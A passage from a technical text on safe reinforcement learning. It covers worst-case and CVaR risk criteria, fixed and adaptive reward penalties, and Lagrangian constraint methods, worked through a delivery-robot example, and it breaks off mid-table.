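Here $\Omega^\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under $\pi$. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm for it, Q̂-learning. For rewards, its update is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat{Q}(s',b)\Big)$$

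The entries start high and can only fall, so the table holds the worst result the agent has seen so far. García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger that supports the criterion well. One policy averages 311 and can return as little as 44, while another always returns 310 (both figures leave out a common term). Choosing the second policy lowers the agent's average return by 1 and raises its worst return by 266.

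The delivery robot's first crash on the shortcut permanently sets the shortcut's entry to −10, and its first crash on the detour does the same to the detour's entry. The algorithm may then return either route, because their worst cases are equal even if one leads to a crash once in ten deliveries and the other once in a hundred. A single false crash report from a faulty sensor would also stay in the table permanently. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 in a cliff world with random transitions and found it extremely pessimistic. Szlak and Shamir, citing the same work, say such pessimism can do more harm than good. An agent that considers only the worst outcome has little reason to prefer one route to another when every route carries a remote chance of disaster.

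### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the learning rate, and some finance papers use $\alpha$ for the remaining fraction, so that their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) At $\alpha = 1$ it equals the expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The formal definition is

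$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{z}\Big(z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z-G,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

The best $z$ lies at the edge of the worst fraction and is called the value at risk (VaR). The second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. VaR marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in it are. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the shortcut's VaR is 10, the same as it would be if the shortcut never crashed.

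For the robot at $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth of shortcut runs consists of the 10% that crash and another 10% that succeed, so its average is 0. The worst fifth of detour runs contains 1% crashes and 19% successes, for an average of 5.2. More generally,

$$\text{shortcut: } 10 - \frac{2}{\alpha} \ \ (\alpha \ge 0.10) \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 6 - \frac{0.16}{\alpha} \ \ (\alpha \ge 0.01)$$

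The two routes have equal CVaR at $\alpha = 0.46$. Below that value the detour has the higher CVaR, until $\alpha = 0.01$, where both averages include only crashes and equal −10.

### The same number from altered probabilities

CVaR has a second form, the dual form, which matters a good deal for anyone hoping to make an agent safe by changing its data. Let outcome $i$ have probability $p_i$ and return $g_i$. Then

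$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\ \sum_i p_i\,\xi_i\,g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i p_i\,\xi_i = 1$$

Each $\xi_i$ multiplies the probability of one outcome. The minimum puts as much weight as it can on the worst outcomes, up to a factor of $1/\alpha$, and takes the weight from the best ones. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the limit is a factor of 5. The shortcut's crash probability rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the detour's from 0.01 to 0.05. The ordinary expected rewards at these altered probabilities are

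$$\text{shortcut: } 0.50 \times 10 + 0.50 \times (-10) = 0$$

$$\text{detour: } 0.95 \times 6 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 5.2$$

If ordinary Q-learning trains on transitions in which crashes on both routes are five times as common as in reality, its Q-values for the two routes converge to 0 and 5.2, and the robot takes the detour. These match the earlier CVaR values, so resampling might produce risk aversion without changing the objective.

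The right multiplier depends on the action as well as on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the factor may be as high as 20, but the shortcut's crash probability can rise only tenfold before it reaches 1, while the detour's rises twentyfold, to 0.20. Tasks with many steps add a complication, because the formula reweights whole runs by their total return, whereas a learner that replays transitions reweights single steps.

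### Risk over the whole run, or at every step

An agent can apply CVaR once to the total return, which researchers call static risk, or again at each step to the value of what follows. The two can lead to opposite policies. Suppose the robot makes twenty independent deliveries a day and loses 10 points in a crash, but a crash doesn't end the day. Taking the shortcut every time earns an average of 160 points a day, which is 200 minus 20 for each of two expected crashes. In the worst fifth of days, the robot crashes about four times and earns 121. Twenty detours earn 104 in their worst fifth of days. The shortcut therefore has the higher static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, because crashes average out over the day. Applied at each delivery, CVaR is 0 for every shortcut and 5.2 for every detour, so the day's totals are 0 and 104, and the detour is better.

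In terms of altered probabilities, the step-by-step version may multiply the chance of a crash by 5 at every delivery. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, showed what the static version allows instead. Imagine an adversary who multiplies the transition probabilities by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots, \delta_T$ along a run. The static CVaR equals the worst expected result the adversary can cause, provided that

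$$\delta_1\,\delta_2 \cdots \delta_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

on every possible run. The adversary has one budget for the whole run and can't make the worst happen every time. This also makes CVaR a guard against an inaccurate model, as long as the errors fit within the budget.

Step-by-step risk is easier to compute than static CVaR. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that it restores dynamic programming, the method behind Q-learning of working backwards from later values to earlier ones, while static CVaR leads to a harder problem in which the altered probabilities depend on history. The drawback is that a policy's step-by-step risk no longer depends only on the distribution of its returns, so an auditor could not calculate it from a list of daily totals alone. If one draw in the morning settled all twenty shortcut results, the robot's daily totals would have the same distribution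 as before, but their step-by-step value would be 121 instead of 0.

Researchers also favour step-by-step measures because they are time-consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this to mean that if two plans have the same cost today and one is no riskier from tomorrow on, that plan must also be no riskier when assessed today. Under a static objective, an agent's original plan may no longer be optimal halfway through, so *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) treats static CVaR as a commitment made in advance.

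However, time consistency is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. For any policy that no other policy beats uniformly, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds that static risk measures have more than one set of dynamic equations, and whether a policy counts as consistent can depend on which set is used. An operator still has to ask which measure of risk the agent's consistency refers to.

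### Splitting static CVaR over time

Chow and colleagues tried to keep static CVaR and dynamic programming together. They added the current risk level $y$ to the state, starting at $y = \alpha$. Written for rewards, their recursion is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a\ \min_{\xi}\ \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s',\,y\,\xi(s'))\big]$$

with $\xi(s') \le 1/y$ and the altered probabilities summing to 1. When the adversary multiplies the chance of a bad state by $\xi$, the risk level there rises to $y\xi$ and the remaining budget shrinks. If the adversary spends the whole budget on one transition, $y$ reaches 1 and the agent maximises the plain average from then on.

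Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, a collision cost 40 and ended the run, and one move in twenty went in a random direction. After the agents had planned on an accurate map, the researchers shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. The agent that minimised expected cost failed in over 120 of 400 runs. An agent with $\alpha = 0.11$ failed in 5, and its successful runs cost only 4% more.

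However, the recursion does not always find the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one it receives 10, and in the other it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR is the average of the worse half of all runs. This average is 0 if the agent chooses the certain 0. If it gambles, the worse half consists of all the runs that lose 50 and some that earn 10, and averages −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion returns 4.

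The error arises because the recursion lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has picked the probabilities. A real agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities for it. In the recursion, the agent can take the certain 0 if the adversary puts little weight on the state with the choice, and the gamble if the adversary puts a lot of weight there, but no single policy can do both. At the adversary's best choice the two actions tie, so an implementation could return the gamble, whose true CVaR is −14. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this.

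Hau and colleagues confirmed that the decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy, and found that a similar decomposition of VaR also works for optimisation. The grid results of Chow and colleagues are still valid as counts of failed runs, but nothing guarantees that their policy was the best for its risk level.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, analyzed the failure further and showed that any error in the recursion overstates a policy's CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is. They also built an MDP in which no single policy that takes the risk level as input is optimal at every initial level, regardless of the algorithm used to find it. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

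A sound alternative starts from the definition with $z$. For a fixed $z$, the agent minimises the expectation of how far the total reward falls below $z$ at the end of the run. This is an ordinary expectation, and the agent can minimise it if the state includes the reward collected so far, much as a total cost limit requires the state to include the remaining budget. The result of Hau and colleagues doesn't affect this method. Its drawback is that the running total can take a great many values, which makes the state space large. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proposes a new recursion for static CVaR and points out that most existing methods search only among policies that depend on the current state alone, which is not enough.

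### When the shortcut pays 100

Even a perfect algorithm for these criteria would not enforce the operator's limit of 0.05. The table gives the robot's scores before and after the shortcut's reward rises from 10 to 100. The shortcut's crash probability is 0.10 in both cases.

| Criterion | Shortcut paying 10 | Shortcut paying 100 | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 8 | 89 | 5.84 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.4 | −19.9 | 5.59 |
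| Exponential utility, β = −0.1 | 5.06 | 13.02 | 5.61 |
| Worst case | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 45 | 5.2 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, an agent that maximizes CVaR takes the detour when the shortcut's reward is 10. When the reward is 100, it takes the shortcut, which has a CVaR of 45 compared with 5.2 for the detour. The choice changes once the reward exceeds 20.40. The agent is as risk-averse as before, but its aversion is to low returns, so high rewards on the successful runs in the tail offset the crashes.

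In this problem, maximising CVaR at a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.05 does enforce the operator's limit. The worst twentieth of shortcut runs are all crashes, so the shortcut scores −10 however much the customer pays, while the detour scores 2.8. The robot therefore always takes the detour and earns 5.84, instead of the 6.80 available within the limit. This works only because every crash returns −10 and no other outcome is as bad. Suppose the customer pays the 100 on delivery and the robot crashes on the way home. A crashed run now returns 90, which is better than a successful detour. The shortcut then scores higher on every criterion in the table, including the worst case, and on CVaR at every $\alpha$, so risk aversion about reward does not imply a limit on harm.

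The remedy is to apply the risk measure to harm itself. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) does this with the exponential criterion. It defines a signal equal to the logarithm of the probability that the next state is safe, and shows that the exponential criterion of this signal gives the long-run rate at which the probability of having stayed safe decays. The reward does not affect this rate. The method makes staying safe as likely as possible, but it does not let the user set a limit, such as 0.05, on the probability of harm.

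CVaR of cost does take one. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run. High values are now the bad ones, so the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{w}\Big(w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-w,\,0)\big]\Big) \le d$$

In words, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs must be at most $d$. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (Spaan and co-authors, 2022) estimates the distribution of accumulated cost and applies this kind of constraint, because limiting only the expected cost can leave prohibitively large costs in the tail.

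For the delivery robot, with a cost of 1 for a crash, the CVaR of cost is the crash probability divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $d = 0.25$, the constraint allows crash probabilities up to 0.05, however much reward the shortcut gives. In this example, the constraint is equivalent to limiting expected cost to 0.05. Setting $d = 1$ would allow any crash probability.

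A limit on CVaR does more when costs vary in size, as they do in the warehouse. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the steady policy has a CVaR of 1. The erratic policy spends 100 steps in the walkway in one run of a hundred, so its worst 5% of runs average 20 steps. A CVaR limit of 1 allows the steady policy and rules out the erratic one, which a limit on expected cost could not do. It also guarantees that at most 5% of runs exceed a cost of 1, so it implies the chance constraint on total cost that Lu and Yi study. But CVaR is still an average within the tail, so a robot that spent all 100 steps in the walkway in one run out of 2,000, and stayed out of it otherwise, would meet the limit exactly.

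## Changing the reward by a fixed amount

Designers usually first try to make an agent safer by changing its reward. In the simplest case, they choose the change before training and keep it fixed. One well-known kind of change can never make an unsafe optimal policy safe. A large enough penalty on harm can make the optimal policy safe, but the size required depends on nearly everything in the problem except the operator's limit.

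### Shaping that cancels out

Reward shaping means adding a term to the reward to steer learning. A robot that gets no reward until it makes a delivery may wander for a long time before its first success, so a designer might add a small bonus for each metre of progress. Such bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it received a bonus for approaching its goal and no penalty for riding away.

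Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer chooses any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

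because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the run started and on nothing the agent did. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the optimal policies stay optimal.

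Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but an unsafe optimal policy remains optimal and unsafe. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if each state's potential equals its optimal value, every state has an optimal value of zero in the shaped problem. For the delivery robot, the potential at the fork would be 8. The shortcut's expected reward becomes 0 and the detour's becomes −2.16, so the shaping only makes it easier for the robot to learn to take the shortcut.

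A crash penalty can look like this kind of shaping. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the designer gives the crashed state a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of zero. A crash then adds a shaping reward of $0.9 \times (-50) = -45$. If the run continues in the crashed state, each later step adds $0.9 \times (-50) + 50 = 5$, and these rewards have a discounted total of 45, which exactly cancels the penalty. If the run ends at the crash, nothing cancels the −45, so it is an ordinary penalty and the theorem no longer applies.

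Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can alter the optimal policy in some environment. A designer who wants to replace an unsafe optimal policy therefore needs one of these other changes, though not every one will work. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given problem, including penalties too small to alter them.

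### Where the robot switches

With a cost of 1 for each crash, the penalised reward subtracts $\lambda$ points per crash, on top of the −10 that a crash already brings. The two routes are then worth

$$\text{shortcut: } 8 - 0.10\,\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } 5.84 - 0.01\,\lambda$$

The two routes have equal expected reward after the penalty when $0.09\,\lambda = 2.16$, which gives $\lambda = 24$. Below 24, the robot always takes the shortcut and crashes with probability 0.10, as it would with no penalty. Above 24, it always takes the detour and crashes with probability 0.01. Any penalty above 24 therefore enforces the limit of 0.05, but the robot earns 5.84 per delivery instead of the 6.80 it could earn within the limit.

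At a penalty of exactly 24, both routes score 5.60, and so does every mixture of them. The best feasible policy, which takes the shortcut with probability 4/9, is therefore optimal, but so is taking the shortcut every time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives an even smaller example, in which the agent has one safe action and one unsafe one, and should take the unsafe one a tenth of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, and at 10 every other policy is optimal too. A constrained MDP always has a penalty weight at which the best feasible policy is among the optimal ones, but that weight doesn't enforce the constraint, because policies that violate it can be optimal too.

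The calculation of 24 doesn't use the operator's limit, so the robot would still switch at the same point if the limit were 0.02 or 0.09.

However, the penalty needed to make the robot take the detour depends strongly on the customer's payment. If the payment for using the shortcut rises from 10 to 20, the shortcut's expected reward before the penalty is 17, and the robot switches to the detour at a penalty of $11.16/0.09 = 124$. For a payment of $m$, it switches at $10m - 76$. A penalty of 50 keeps the robot on the detour when the shortcut pays 10, but once the shortcut pays more than 12.60, the robot returns to it and crashes on one delivery in ten.

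Making the shortcut safer can also make the penalty too small. Suppose better flooring lowers the shortcut's crash probability from 0.10 to 0.07, which is still over the limit. The shortcut is now worth 8.60 before the penalty, so the robot prefers the detour only if $\lambda$ exceeds $2.76/0.06 = 46$. If $\lambda$ had been set to 30, the robot would switch from the detour to the shortcut and break the limit.

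### When a large enough penalty is guaranteed to work

Fixed penalties have the strongest guarantees when no harm is allowed and the environment is deterministic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) derives how large the penalty must be in that case. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step afterwards. Some states are not yet unsafe but make harm inevitable, as when the car is too close to the wall to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows from any such state within $H$ steps.

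The best an unsafe action can do is earn $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ for ever after. A safe action allows the agent to stay safe indefinitely, which is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying both values by $1-\gamma$ shows that the safe action is better if

$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,(C + r_{\max}) < r_{\min}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

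With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of 10 steps requires $C$ to exceed 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on entering the unsafe state. The equivalent single penalty is 173 for a horizon of 100 steps and about 15,100 for 500 steps. Discounting reduces the penalty's effect on the decision that caused the harm, so harm that takes more steps to arrive requires a much larger penalty.

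Massiani and colleagues proved a similar result and studied what determines the threshold. In one example, a robot driving on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end, but if it falls off the edge, it gains reward during the fall and receives a penalty when it hits the ground. The penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, measured on the time scale of the agent's discounting, and 295 if it takes five. They advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which in this example is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the ground.

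A second example is a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite was rewarded only for holding the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When it also earned reward for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect some of that reward on its way to failure, and the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for a step. A reward that was instead reduced for high speed and thrust required a penalty of 136. An engineer who adjusts the task reward to speed up learning may therefore need to raise the safety penalty.

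Above the threshold, a larger penalty does not, in theory, make the optimal agent perform worse, because that agent never incurs it. This requires that the agent can avoid harm completely. Massiani and colleagues also assume that the agent finds the exact optimum, and they leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the values.

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on four simulated walking and running robots. The agent learned a model of its own movements, looked ten steps ahead, and calculated $C$ from the rewards it had seen so far. It matched or exceeded the reward of several other safe learning methods with far fewer violations. Some violations remained, partly because the learned model was imperfect. The experiments departed from the theory by averaging over several models instead of planning for the worst case among them, which hindered exploration.

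Guarantees are harder to get when the environment is random. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension that calls an action irrecoverable if it leads to harm with probability at least $p$, however well the agent behaves afterwards. They assume that any such action leads to harm within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. Their bound on the penalty $C$ has $q\gamma^{H} - p$ in the denominator, so $q$ has to be noticeably larger than $p$. But they also say that $q$ can never exceed $p$. If that were true, no penalty would satisfy their condition when rewards can be positive.

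The remark is too strong, and the delivery robot is a counterexample. With $p = 0.05$, the robot's only irrecoverable action is the shortcut, which has $q = 0.10$. The method can work here because no route has a crash probability between 0.01 and 0.10. If the robot had routes at every level of risk, some route's risk would always be just above the limit, and the bound would be useless.

Randomness in the agent itself also rules out perfect safety. Many algorithms use entropy regularisation, a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and the resulting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, a large enough penalty can still make such a policy safe to within $\delta$.

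This kind of randomness helps the delivery robot. If the robot chooses each route with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, a penalty of about 26.5 makes it take the shortcut with probability 4/9. It then crashes with probability 0.05 and earns the full 6.80. But the designer must know both crash probabilities and both payments to calculate this penalty, and with a penalty of 24 the crash probability would be 0.055.

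### Charging only for overspending

A fixed penalty per unit of cost also works poorly when the operator sets a limit on total cost. Suppose the warehouse robot can cross the staff walkway up to twice in a run. Each crossing saves time worth 3 points and has a cost of 1, and the operator allows a total cost of 1 per run. The robot crosses twice if the penalty per crossing is below 3 and never crosses if it is above 3, so no fixed penalty makes a single crossing the only optimal behaviour.

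The designer can solve this by including the remaining budget in the state and penalizing the robot only for exceeding the budget. The first crossing then incurs no penalty, and the second incurs a penalty larger than its benefit, so the robot crosses once.

In *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method for limits that must hold in every run. A wrapper around the environment adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. Once the budget falls below zero, the wrapper replaces the ordinary reward with a penalty of $n$ at every step. Any standard learning algorithm can then train in the wrapped environment.

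If $n$ is infinite and some policy has a finite expected penalty, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1 and performs at least as well as any other policy that does so. In practice $n$ has to be finite, but Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as $n$ grows. This doesn't guarantee that any particular finite $n$ is safe, since an agent may still accept a small chance of overspending if the gain is large enough.

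In a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with the wrapper stayed within the budget on every test run. Versions that limited only the average cost sometimes went over the budget. Each policy had 100 test runs, so a policy with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%. In Safety Gym, a harder benchmark in which simulated robots drive around hazards, a few runs with the wrapper went over the budget.

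The experiments also show why the state should include the budget. Without it, the agent in a double-pendulum task became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that overspent, but the number rose partway back at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this rise to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in this task lie between 0 and 1.

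The budget is in the operator's own units, unlike a penalty weight. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy with starting budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, and it worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining. Their method doesn't prevent violations during training, and they did not address problems with several constraints.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, also track the accumulated cost, but they want to satisfy looser requirements as well. If the total cost $D$ of a run exceeds the limit $d$, the agent pays $\lambda D$, and otherwise it pays nothing. Let $V$ be the best expected return without any constraint, and $V_0$ the best among policies that never exceed the limit. The policy that achieves $V_0$ pays no penalty, so the optimal penalised score is at least $V_0$. Since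 no policy earns more than $V$ before penalties, the optimal policy's expected penalty is at most $V - V_0$. Every run over the limit costs at least $\lambda d$, and so

$$\Pr(D > d) \le \frac{V - V_0}{\lambda\, d}$$

A penalty weight of at least $(V-V_0)/(\alpha d)$ therefore keeps the probability of overspending within $\alpha$.

This argument doesn't yet apply to the delivery robot, because it can crash on either route and so no policy is safe in every run. Suppose the robot may also stay in its depot and earn nothing. Then $V = 8$ and $V_0 = 0$, and with a penalty of $\lambda$ per crash, the same argument limits the crash probability to $8/\lambda$. A penalty of 160 therefore guarantees a crash probability of at most 0.05. The robot switches at a penalty of 24, so the penalty needed for the guarantee is nearly seven times as large as necessary.

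Jiang and colleagues give a similar bound for expected total cost, but sometimes no finite penalty satisfies it. The bound divides by the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy incurs from runs within the limit. The steady warehouse policy uses its whole allowance of 1 in every run, so this difference is zero.

They also prove that a fixed penalty for each run that exceeds its budget produces the best policy for some chance constraint. However, the designer chooses the penalty, and that determines the probability limit, so an operator who starts with a limit of 0.05 still has to search for the matching penalty. The algorithms that Jiang and colleagues tested lower $\lambda$ during training if the agent becomes too cautious, so their penalty isn't fixed in practice.

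### What one reward can express

Skalse and Abate studied how much a single reward can express when it depends only on the current state and action. They considered criteria that rank policies by several totals at once, such as reward and safety. They proved that a single reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the criterion is equivalent to a weighted sum of the totals:

$$J(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_k J_k(\pi)$$

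One version of "maximise reward subject to a threshold on a second quantity" ranks any policy that meets the threshold above any that misses it. Policies that meet the threshold rank by reward, and policies that miss it rank by how close they come. No single reward, including a weighted sum of the two quantities, gives this ranking except in degenerate cases, where every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two quantities rank all policies identically.

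The delivery robot example shows why. As the probability of taking the shortcut rises from 0 to 4/9, the policy improves, because the robot earns more and stays within the limit. Beyond 4/9, the policy breaks the limit and gets worse. A penalised expected reward changes linearly with this probability, so it can't rise and then fall.

A penalty can enforce a limit without ranking every policy correctly, because only the optimal policies have to be safe. A penalty of 50 enforces the robot's limit, with the detour scoring 5.34, the shortcut 3, and staying in the depot 0, but it ranks the unsafe shortcut above the safe depot. An agent that hasn't yet learned about the detour will therefore prefer the shortcut, and so will an engineer who uses the penalised score to choose between a half-trained policy that takes the shortcut and one that stays in the depot.

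The same paper also shows that, for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it the only optimal policy. The designer can give a reward of 0 for the action that the policy would take and −1 for any other action. A reward of 0 for the detour and −1 for the shortcut enforces the robot's limit, however much the customer pays.

But the designer can't write this reward without knowing which policy is safe, and the agent is normally supposed to find that out. The construction also fails for randomised policies such as the robot's 4/9 mixture, because no fixed reward can make such a policy the only optimal one.

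### Signs of a badly set penalty

A penalty can also be too large. If the delivery robot can stay in its depot, its behaviour changes at two points as $\lambda$ increases.

| Penalty weight | Score of shortcut | Score of detour | Score of depot | Robot's choice | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5.84 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.10 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.64 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.10 |
| 50 | 3 | 5.34 | 0 | Detour | 0.01 |
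| 500 | −42 | 0.84 | 0 | Detour | 0.01 |
| 600 | −52 | −0.16 | 0 | Depot | 0 |

The penalty is useful only between 24 and 584. A smaller penalty leaves the crash rate too high. With a larger one, the robot never crashes but also delivers nothing, so a designer who looks only at crashes will think the penalty is working.

If the reward for the shortcut is 70, no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose the detour. The shortcut is then worth 62 before the penalty, so it scores higher than staying at the depot until $\lambda$ reaches 620, and by then the detour's score is already negative. As $\lambda$ increases, the robot switches directly from crashing too often to not delivering at all, even though the detour is still the best deterministic policy within the limit. A designer who sees this jump may waste many training runs looking for a value of $\lambda$ in between.

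Massiani and colleagues warn that negative rewards in safe states can also encourage an agent to fail deliberately. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and a crash ends the run with a penalty of 50. The agent loses a discounted total of 100 points if it stays safe forever, so it does better by crashing immediately.

Some effects appear only during training. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower growth in reward. *ROSARL* (2023) likewise warns that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour and too large a penalty can lengthen training. If an agent is cautious early in training, its penalty may therefore be too large, or it may just need more time. Testing the same agent with a smaller penalty can help show which is the case.

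### The dispute over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They first argue that the right penalty may not exist. In their example, the correct solution lies in the middle of an interval, but a penalty of any size leads to one end or the other. The same problem arises when the shortcut has a reward of 70 and the robot is restricted to deterministic policies. If the robot can randomise, some penalty makes the best feasible policy optimal, but unsafe policies tie with it.

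Their second argument is that finding a good penalty weight takes repeated training runs. In a classification task, they required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the penalty during training met the requirement with 15 of 20 settings. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to 70%. They acknowledge a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed weight. In another task, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding an acceptable penalty took seven training runs.

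These were not reinforcement learning tasks, but the delivery robot example suggests that the same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, because the robot's designer would have to repeat the search whenever the customer's payment changed.

The third argument is about accountability, and it applies even when the penalty works. An auditor can compare a measured crash rate with a limit of 0.05, but can't tell from a penalty weight of 50 what crash rate the designer considered acceptable. A team under pressure to improve performance could lower the weight to 20 and describe the change as routine tuning.

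There are also reasons to keep fixed penalties. Ramirez and colleagues accept that such penalties suit preferences with no natural threshold, such as a wish for smoother driving. Fixed penalties are also simple to implement and often work well enough. Methods built for constraints can oscillate or fail to converge, and a limit that holds on training data may not hold on new data, although penalties share this last problem.

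*Viability of Future Actions* argues for penalties under entropy regularisation, where the solution to a safety-constrained problem tends to keep a distance from danger. Solving that problem directly requires knowing which states are safe, but a penalty lets an agent approximate the solution without that knowledge. *ROSARL* avoids guessing the penalty by estimating, during training, the smallest one that minimises the probability of harm. This penalty suits harm that nobody would trade for reward, but if an operator allows a crash probability of 0.05, the agent gives up reward to reduce a risk that the operator has already accepted.

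## Adjusting the penalty until the constraint holds

With a fixed penalty, the designer must guess a weight in points of reward, even though the operator stated the limit in crashes. Lagrangian methods let the designer supply the limit directly. Training then raises the penalty weight whenever the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it whenever the agent stays under. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violating the constraint.

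Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $d$ the limit. The Lagrangian combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For any given $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. Training alternates between two steps. The agent finds the policy $\pi_\lambda$ that is best at the current $\lambda$, and then the multiplier moves in proportion to the amount by which that policy's cost exceeds the limit:

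$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_\lambda) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier is kept from going below zero because a negative value would reward the agent for doing harm.

### The delivery robot under a moving penalty

The shortcut exceeds the operator's limit by 0.05 and the detour is 0.04 below it. With $\eta = 100$, each update therefore adds 5 to $\lambda$ if the robot is on the shortcut and subtracts 4 if it is on the detour. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, which avoids an exact tie at 24. It climbs to 20.5 in four updates, with the robot on the shortcut throughout, and then goes through this cycle:

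| λ before the update | Best route | Crash probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | Shortcut | 0.10 | +5 |
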